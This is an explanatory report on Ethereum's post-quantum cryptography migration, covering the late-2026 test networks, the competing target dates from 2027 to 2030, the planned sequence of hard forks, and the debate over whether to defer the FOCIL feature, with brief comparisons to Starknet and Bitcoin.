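On 23 November, the Foundation was testing a network that Basis Desk calls an "initial consensus-layer devnet". It seems to have been the first in a new series in which developers add the signatures to the software that validators already run.

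The best evidence for this is the plan for the next network from ethPandaOps, the Foundation team that sets up test networks. According to EconoTimes, the plan includes eight consensus clients. Six (Lighthouse, Prysm, Nimbus, Teku, Lodestar and Grandine) run on Ethereum today. The other two are ethlambda, from the earlier series, and Silver. All eight would connect to Geth, an established client for processing transactions.

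The previous network had 20 nodes and 10,000 validators. EconoTimes mentions monitoring only for Lighthouse, so Lighthouse almost certainly took part, but there is no public list of the others. It is also unclear whether this was the network the Foundation had running on 23 November or one that followed within days.

Two networks share the name pq-devnet-2, which makes the history harder to follow. The plan uses it for the next network, but LambdaClass' *Introducing ethlambda* used it for a network in the earlier series that had a target date of January 2026.

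The next network would use leanXMSS signatures and a hash-based source of randomness, but it is less certain which hash function they would run on. Danga dates the recommendation of Keccak-256 to 24 November, a day after the Foundation reported its test, so the software already running may well have used Poseidon. If it did, developers will have to repeat its speed measurements with Keccak.

Neither Basis Desk nor EconoTimes reports results from the November network, such as how often it finalized or how much data its nodes exchanged. The announcement is evidence that work on the established clients has begun, but all the measurements and known failures come from the earlier series.

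### The plan for 65,536 validators

ethPandaOps set 8 December as the target for the next network. On 3 December some work on compatibility, monitoring and the grouping of validators was still unfinished, so the date could slip.

The test would use 182 nodes and vary how many committees, or groups of validators, vote in each slot. A voting round has 32 slots, so 65,536 validators would cast 2,048 votes per slot. EconoTimes gives the largest and smallest committee sizes and reports that each arrangement would run for eight rounds in a cycle of 40, which is enough for five arrangements. Committee size presumably doubles from one arrangement to the next. The last column assumes signatures of 2,524 bytes.

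| Committees per slot | Validators in each | Raw signatures per committee |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 0.3 MB |
| 8 | 256 | 0.6 MB |
| 4 | 512 | 1.3 MB |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2.6 MB |
| 1 | 2,048 | 5.2 MB |

The middle row is the closest to Ethereum today, where each committee has about 440 validators. The test could therefore give a realistic idea of one aggregator's workload, and the last two rows would show how much spare capacity the aggregator has.

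Developers plan three launches several hours apart, the first of the basic version and the other two of a variant called waggle. One of the waggle launches will use "announce-and-pull" transport, in which a node announces a message to its neighbours and sends it only to those that request it. Without this, nodes often receive the same message from several neighbours. The duplicates hardly matter with 96-byte signatures, but with 2.5 KB signatures they could use more bandwidth than the votes themselves.

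The test network would handle only a fourteenth of the votes that Ethereum does. Proving should scale fairly well, because merging four proofs at a time takes two stages for 16 committees and three for the 64 on the live network. Message delivery is harder to predict, because a proof has to reach most of Ethereum's thousands of nodes in time, and their connections vary widely. Only 25 of the 182 test nodes would be small, while 127 would be "supernodes", so the test may reveal little about home stakers.

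The test would also have to run long enough to reach the 9,000 slots at which Zeam's network stalled in July. At 12 seconds a slot, that would take about 30 hours, or seven full cycles, with each arrangement lasting about 51 minutes before the next began.

A devnet also can't test how people behave. Its operators create all the keys with a script, so nobody has to find a seed in a safe or risks restoring an old backup by mistake. No real money is at stake, so attackers have little reason to target it.

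Public test networks, where volunteers run their own machines, come closer. In August 2020, a few months before the Beacon Chain started, a faulty time server made Prysm's clocks jump by hours on a public network called Medalla. Most validators there used Prysm, and Medalla went for days without reliable finality even though the cryptography was working correctly.

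## The target dates and what is being postponed

Since early 2026, people working on Ethereum have named target dates from 2027 to 2030 for its new cryptography. They don't all mean the same thing by "finished", and none of the dates binds the independent client teams.

### How the date moved

In January 2026 the Foundation made post-quantum security a top strategic priority and set up a team for it. The Quantum Insider's *Ethereum Foundation Elevates Post-Quantum Security to Top Strategic Priority* (2026) reports that the Foundation also offered $2 million in research prizes. The team brought researchers and client engineers together to prepare production code, according to BlockEden.xyz.

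In February, Buterin published a roadmap for replacing the vulnerable parts. For users' accounts, it relied on frame transactions, which would let an account choose its own signature scheme. BlockEden.xyz expected those in the second half of 2026. The Foundation's draft long-range plan, the Strawmap, was broader. BingX's *Ethereum Foundation details 2029 “Strawmap” with 7 hard forks for quantum resistance* describes seven hard forks ending in 2029, with the first two, Glamsterdam and Hegotá, expected to ship in 2026.

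In March the Ethereum Foundation launched its *Post-Quantum Ethereum* website, with milestones for each part of the network. According to a disclaimer, the answers there give the post-quantum team's own view as of early 2026.

Estimates in the following months were a little later. In July Buterin expected a broader set of upgrades, called Lean Ethereum, to roll out over three to four years, according to Cointelegraph's *Vitalik Buterin shares top priorities for new 'Lean Ethereum' strawmap* (2026). That would complete the rollout between mid-2029 and mid-2030. Thomas Coratger, who leads the post-quantum team, gave 2030 as the target for validators' votes in an interview described in The Block's *EF researcher explains Ethereum’s plan to tackle the quantum threat*.

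In its September plan, the Ethereum Foundation treated a target date as a commitment for the first time, promising quantum resistance for votes, accounts and rollup data by December 2029. AI played no part in the choice of date, which was in line with the targets that Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft had set for themselves. The Foundation assumed that a quantum computer could break today's cryptography as early as 2030, but it called this assumption deliberately aggressive and said that such a machine might never be built.

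Two months later, AI was central to the discussion. On 3 November, at Ethereum's developer conference Devcon in Mumbai, Drake said he hoped for a full transition by December 2028. *Ethereum's 2029 Quantum Target Is Separate From Drake's Broader 2028 Hope* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that this went beyond what the Foundation had promised because it included protection against AI. But *Ethereum apunta a diciembre de 2028 para su salto postcuántico* (Maldonado, 2026) notes that his date doesn't cover moving people's wallets, which is a separate job.

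Ethlabs then proposed making Ethereum "pqai-ready" in 2027, meaning that validators' votes would use post-quantum cryptography and every account would have a way to switch to it. Higher throughput, or "pqai-scaled", was a stretch goal for later. According to Basis Desk's *Ethlabs Proposes Ethereum Post-Quantum Pivot for 2027* (2026), Ethlabs chose the date because the US government had moved its own target for dealing with quantum risk from 2035 to 2030, and because an internal OpenAI model had found and patched roughly 1,000 vulnerabilities in Linux.

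The summary of "pqai-ready" doesn't mention rollup data, which the Foundation's target includes. Leaving it out would make the 2027 date easier to meet, but rollup data may be among the first things worth an expensive attack.

### Which date counts

| Date | Who named it | What would be finished | Whom it commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The Foundation, in the draft Strawmap | Seven hard forks | Nobody |
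| Mid-2029 to mid-2030 | Buterin, in July | Lean Ethereum as a whole | Nobody |
| December 2029 | The Foundation's protocol group, on 7 September | Quantum resistance for votes, accounts and data | The group's own staff, about 60 people |
| December 2028 | Drake, on 3 November | The same, plus protection against AI | Nobody, since he called it a hope |
| During 2027 | Ethlabs, on 11 November | Votes, and a way for every account to switch | Ethlabs, if it keeps its word |
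| Mid-2028 | The Foundation, according to Drake on 1 December | Post-quantum and AI-resistant upgrades | Unclear |

On 23 November Basis Desk reported that the Foundation had an internal deadline of 2029, and Danga reported the same two days later. On 1 December EconoTimes quoted Drake as saying that the Foundation had moved its target to mid-2028 and might go faster. The Foundation itself doesn't appear to have published the change.

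The Foundation may have changed its mind within that week, or Drake may have been describing the date the researchers now work towards. Ethlabs had earlier apparently treated Drake's hope at Devcon as policy, writing on 11 November that the Foundation had already moved from 2029 to 2028. Until the Foundation confirms otherwise, mid-2028 is best read as a working target and December 2029 as the formal one.

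In September the Foundation said it would treat its deadline as non-negotiable until a review in January 2027, when it would reassess quantum progress with the help of outside experts. But experts on quantum hardware can't say much about whether an AI system will find a better attack on elliptic curves. The Foundation would need cryptanalysts to judge that, and those who know most about the unpublished discoveries may not be free to discuss them.

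Even a firm decision in January would bind only the Foundation. Its protocol group includes the Geth team, but the other client teams choose their own work.

### What has to ship first

The September plan puts full post-quantum protection five forks after Glamsterdam. The letters in the table are placeholders for upgrades not yet named.

| Fork | Main contents | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
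| Glamsterdam | New division of labour in making blocks, parallel processing, new gas prices | Frees developers for the later forks |
| Hegotá | FOCIL and frame transactions | Lets accounts leave elliptic curves |
| I\* | Separate systems for producing and finalizing blocks, registry of new validator keys | Prepares validators |
| J\* | Post-quantum heartbeat, hash-based data checks, hash-based transactions | Keeps Ethereum running with reduced guarantees |
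| K\* | Mandatory proofs that blocks are correct | Mostly scaling |
| L\* | Post-quantum votes | Restores full finality |

Developers may swap the main contents of K\* and L\*, which would move the new votes one fork earlier and mandatory proofs one fork later. The Foundation was already considering the swap in September, so it was willing to delay some scaling work before AI became its main argument.

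Glamsterdam contains no post-quantum cryptography, but it is delaying everything else. Most proposers now buy the contents of their blocks from specialist builders, through intermediaries they have to trust. Glamsterdam would handle that trade through Ethereum's protocol. It would also require each block to list the accounts and storage it accesses, so that nodes can process non-overlapping transactions in parallel.

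In February the Ethereum Foundation (2026) planned to ship Glamsterdam in the first half of 2026 and Hegotá later in the year. By September Glamsterdam's target had moved to December, and it has since slipped into 2027. Hegotá can't ship in 2026 either, because client teams didn't expect to start building it until towards the end of the year.

The Hegotá review, which the Ethereum Foundation published on the same day as its September plan, gives the best public account of what went wrong. Two retrospectives on Glamsterdam had found that people proposing features often underestimate their complexity, that complexity compounds, and that testing is the scarcest resource. The review also mentions unusual cases in how Ethereum charges for computation, which "the last fork paid for dearly". That presumably means Glamsterdam, which changes many gas prices. These lessons predate the latest delay,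 so they explain the slip to December better than the one into 2027.

A little arithmetic shows why complexity compounds. If a fork has *n* features and any two of them might interfere with each other, testers have

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs to consider. The Foundation counted 2 features that Hegotá must have and 15 more that it expected to ship, which makes 136 pairs. Removing one feature from the list eliminates 16 of them. Most pairs are harmless, but developers have to find out which ones aren't.

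### Hegotá's two main features

The Foundation wrote in September that Hegotá "is not the PQ fork" but would determine whether the later forks arrive on time. Hegotá's most direct contribution is frame transactions, which nine groups or experts at the Foundation gave an average grade of 3.89 out of 4.

The Foundation also wants two smaller changes that would disable an account's old elliptic-curve key once the owner has installed a better one. EIP-8298 would turn an account that borrows code into a full smart contract account. EIP-8151 would then make Ethereum's built-in signature check, ecrecover, reject the old key for any address with code of its own. Both received middling grades, 2.17 and 2, but the Foundation put them among the features it expects to ship.

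The other main feature, FOCIL, has nothing to do with quantum computers. Its full name is fork-choice enforced inclusion lists, and its purpose is to stop the few companies that build most blocks from shutting out someone's transactions. It works like this:

1. In every slot, the protocol picks 16 validators at random.
2. Each of them publishes a list of valid transactions that are waiting for a place in a block.
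3. The builder has to include the listed transactions, unless they have become invalid or the block is full.
4. Other validators compare the block with the lists and refuse to vote for it if a transaction is missing without a good reason.

Only one of the 16 has to list a transaction for this to work. If a share *h* of all validators would list it, the chance that at least one of them is on the committee is

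1 − (1 − *h*)¹⁶

With *h* at 10%, the chance is about 81% in one slot and over 99% within three slots, or 36 seconds. To block a payment, someone would need the cooperation of nearly every validator on the network.

All seven grades for FOCIL were the highest possible, but FOCIL and frame transactions complicate each other. A validator must check that a transaction is valid before listing it. For a frame transaction, that means running the account's own code, which may read data the validator doesn't keep. A companion proposal, EIP-8369, defines which transactions qualify and what validators must check.

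### What should wait

Ethlabs first withdrew its own proposal, Quick Slots, which would have shortened Ethereum's 12-second slot. Quick Slots was unlikely to make it into Hegotá anyway. The Foundation's researchers had liked it, but its engineers had given it the lowest grade because so many other timings depend on slot length. The Foundation had set four conditions for promoting it: a full specification, a working prototype, a study of the effects on other software, and an assurance that it wouldn't complicate the new voting system. Nobody could give that assurance until the new voting system had a specification.

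Withdrawing it still makes sense, because shorter slots would have given aggregators, which often ran late on this year's test networks, even less time.

FOCIL is a much bigger sacrifice. Ethlabs suggested scheduling it only if the 2027 target remained achievable. It worried that FOCIL could delay the validators' side of Hegotá, while frame transactions could ship earlier without it. It also saw open questions about how FOCIL would work with EIP-8288, which uses one proof to cover all the signatures in a block, and with a post-quantum version of Gasper, Ethereum's current voting system.

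EIP-8288 seems to raise a real problem. Under that draft, signatures travel separately from transactions, so a committee could demand that a builder include a transaction before the builder has a proof of its signature. The rules would have to specify whether a missing proof excuses the builder for leaving the transaction out. If it does, a dishonest builder could claim never to have received the proof.

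The Foundation plans to rebuild the voting system in I\* and give it new signatures later. Adding hash-based signatures to Gasper, the existing system, would skip the rebuild, and Ethereum is unlikely to meet a 2027 target any other way. The developers would probably have to redo part of the work afterwards.

In September the Foundation opposed nearly all additions to the validators' side of Hegotá other than FOCIL, because each would take time from the people who have to prepare I\* and J\*. FOCIL takes time from the same people, so the Foundation's reasoning is also an unintended argument for deferring FOCIL.

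The first argument for keeping FOCIL is that a payment network has a serious flaw today if a handful of companies can censor it, whereas the attack on Ethereum's cryptography may not come for years. Censorship resistance also matters for the migration, since an owner who can't get a transaction into a block can't switch to a safer key. FOCIL is much further along than the post-quantum work, and EIP-8272, a planned feature for private payments, is meant to benefit from FOCIL's guarantees.

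Postponing FOCIL to I\* would spare developers from building it for a voting system they intend to replace, but it would add work to an upgrade that already has to introduce the replacement and register nearly 900,000 validator keys.

A similar argument applies to scaling. Hash-based signatures would make payments much more expensive unless the shared proofs are ready. If Ethereum postpones everything that adds capacity, its users could have safe accounts they can't afford to use. The Foundation also says that work on mandatory block proofs produces formal verification tools and verified cryptographic components, which the post-quantum upgrade needs too.

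The disagreement is over a rule in the Foundation's September review that if a must-ship feature is at risk, the schedule should be delayed before the feature is dropped. That is a good rule when a delay does little harm. Ethlabs wants to drop the feature first, which is better if each month of delay carries a real chance of theft. On balance, the case for being ready to drop FOCIL seems stronger, provided that dropping it would save several months. Basis Desk's summary of the proposal doesn't estimate the saving, and without an estimate the client teams have little to weigh against a feature they were about to start building.

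The core developers were supposed to discuss this in their remaining calls of 2026. By early December there was no public report that they had removed FOCIL from Hegotá, so both main features still appear to be scheduled. Only Quick Slots has clearly been dropped so far, and Ethlabs itself withdrew it before the Foundation's announcement.

### Starknet and Bitcoin

Some people who depend on Ethereum think even the faster dates are too slow. Eli Ben-Sasson of StarkWare has called 2029 "too late". He has a commercial interest in an earlier migration, but Anthropic and OpenAI plan to migrate in 2027, so his view is less unusual than it would have been a year ago.

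Starknet, the rollup StarkWare develops, has voted for research into its own post-quantum network. Starknet's proofs already need only hashes, but it still relies on Ethereum to store its data and settle its transactions. A separate network wouldn't have to wait for Ethereum's forks, but it would have to attract its own validators, and its users would lose easy access to Ethereum's money and applications. The vote commits Starknet only to research, so for now it is more a source of pressure on Ethereum's developers than a threat to leave.

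Bitcoin has less to replace than Ethereum because its miners agree on blocks by computing hashes, so it has no valid
signatures to change, and it uses nothing like KZG. It mainly needs new signatures for its users. One draft, BIP-360, would add a kind of address that keeps public keys hidden until the owner spends. In 2025 Jameson Lopp and other developers also proposed blocking payments to old addresses three years after new ones became available, and disabling the old signatures two years later. Even if the new addresses became available in 2027, the old signatures would remain valid until 2032.

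Bitcoin has no organization like the Foundation to set a target and assign dozens of people to it, and its community is much more reluctant to change the rules. Drake told Bankless in March that post-quantum security could set Ethereum apart from Bitcoin. Ethereum's planning does set it apart, but neither network has changed its users' signatures yet.

### Will the dates hold?

Ethereum's record since the Merge gives some idea of how fast developers can ship hard forks.

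| Upgrade | Went live | Months since the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Shapella | April 2023 | 7 |
| Dencun | March 2024 | 11 |
| Pectra | May 2025 | 14 |
| Fusaka | December 2025 | 7 |
| Glamsterdam | 2027 | At least 13 |

If Glamsterdam ships at the end of March 2027, the average gap will be about 11 months. The next table uses that date, only for illustration, to show how quickly the later forks would have to follow to meet each target.

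| Target | Reduced protection in J\* | Full protection in K\*, after the swap | Full protection in L\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 3 months per fork | 2.3 months | 1.8 months |
| June 2028 | 5 months | 3.8 months | 3 months |
| December 2028 | 7 months | 5.3 months | 4.2 months |
| December 2029 | 11 months | 8.3 months | 6.6 months |

At the usual pace, Ethereum would get the reduced protection in December 2029 and full protection in late 2030 or late 2031, depending on the swap. To finish L\* by the Foundation's formal deadline, developers would have to beat their shortest gap between upgrades since the Merge five times in a row. The swap makes December 2029 much more plausible, though still optimistic.

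Developers could meet the 2027 and 2028 targets only by combining forks or leaving out most of their planned features, because testing a finished fork alone takes months. The argument about FOCIL therefore matters more than the exact date. If the January review confirms mid-2028 but keeps the September list of features, the new date won't be credible.

Earlier upgrades have also slipped, but once the client teams agree on a date a few months away, they usually keep it. Developers first hoped to ship Dencun in late 2023 but missed that date. Pectra was delayed after a public test network stopped finalizing in February 2025 because several clients had the wrong address for the contract that receives validators' deposits. In September 2025 the teams picked 3 December for Fusaka, and it went live that day.

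AI could make development faster than it used to be, since agents now write much of the code and many of the proofs, but it hasn't shortened the schedule so far. Glamsterdam slipped by at least six months even though its developers had coding agents throughout 2026. Agents write code quickly, but the bottlenecks were testing and getting several independent teams to agree.

In a real emergency, developers could probably ship an upgrade much sooner, though with fewer features and less testing than they would like. Many past delays were choices to add a feature or run another round of tests, and developers would choose differently if they knew that someone could forge signatures.
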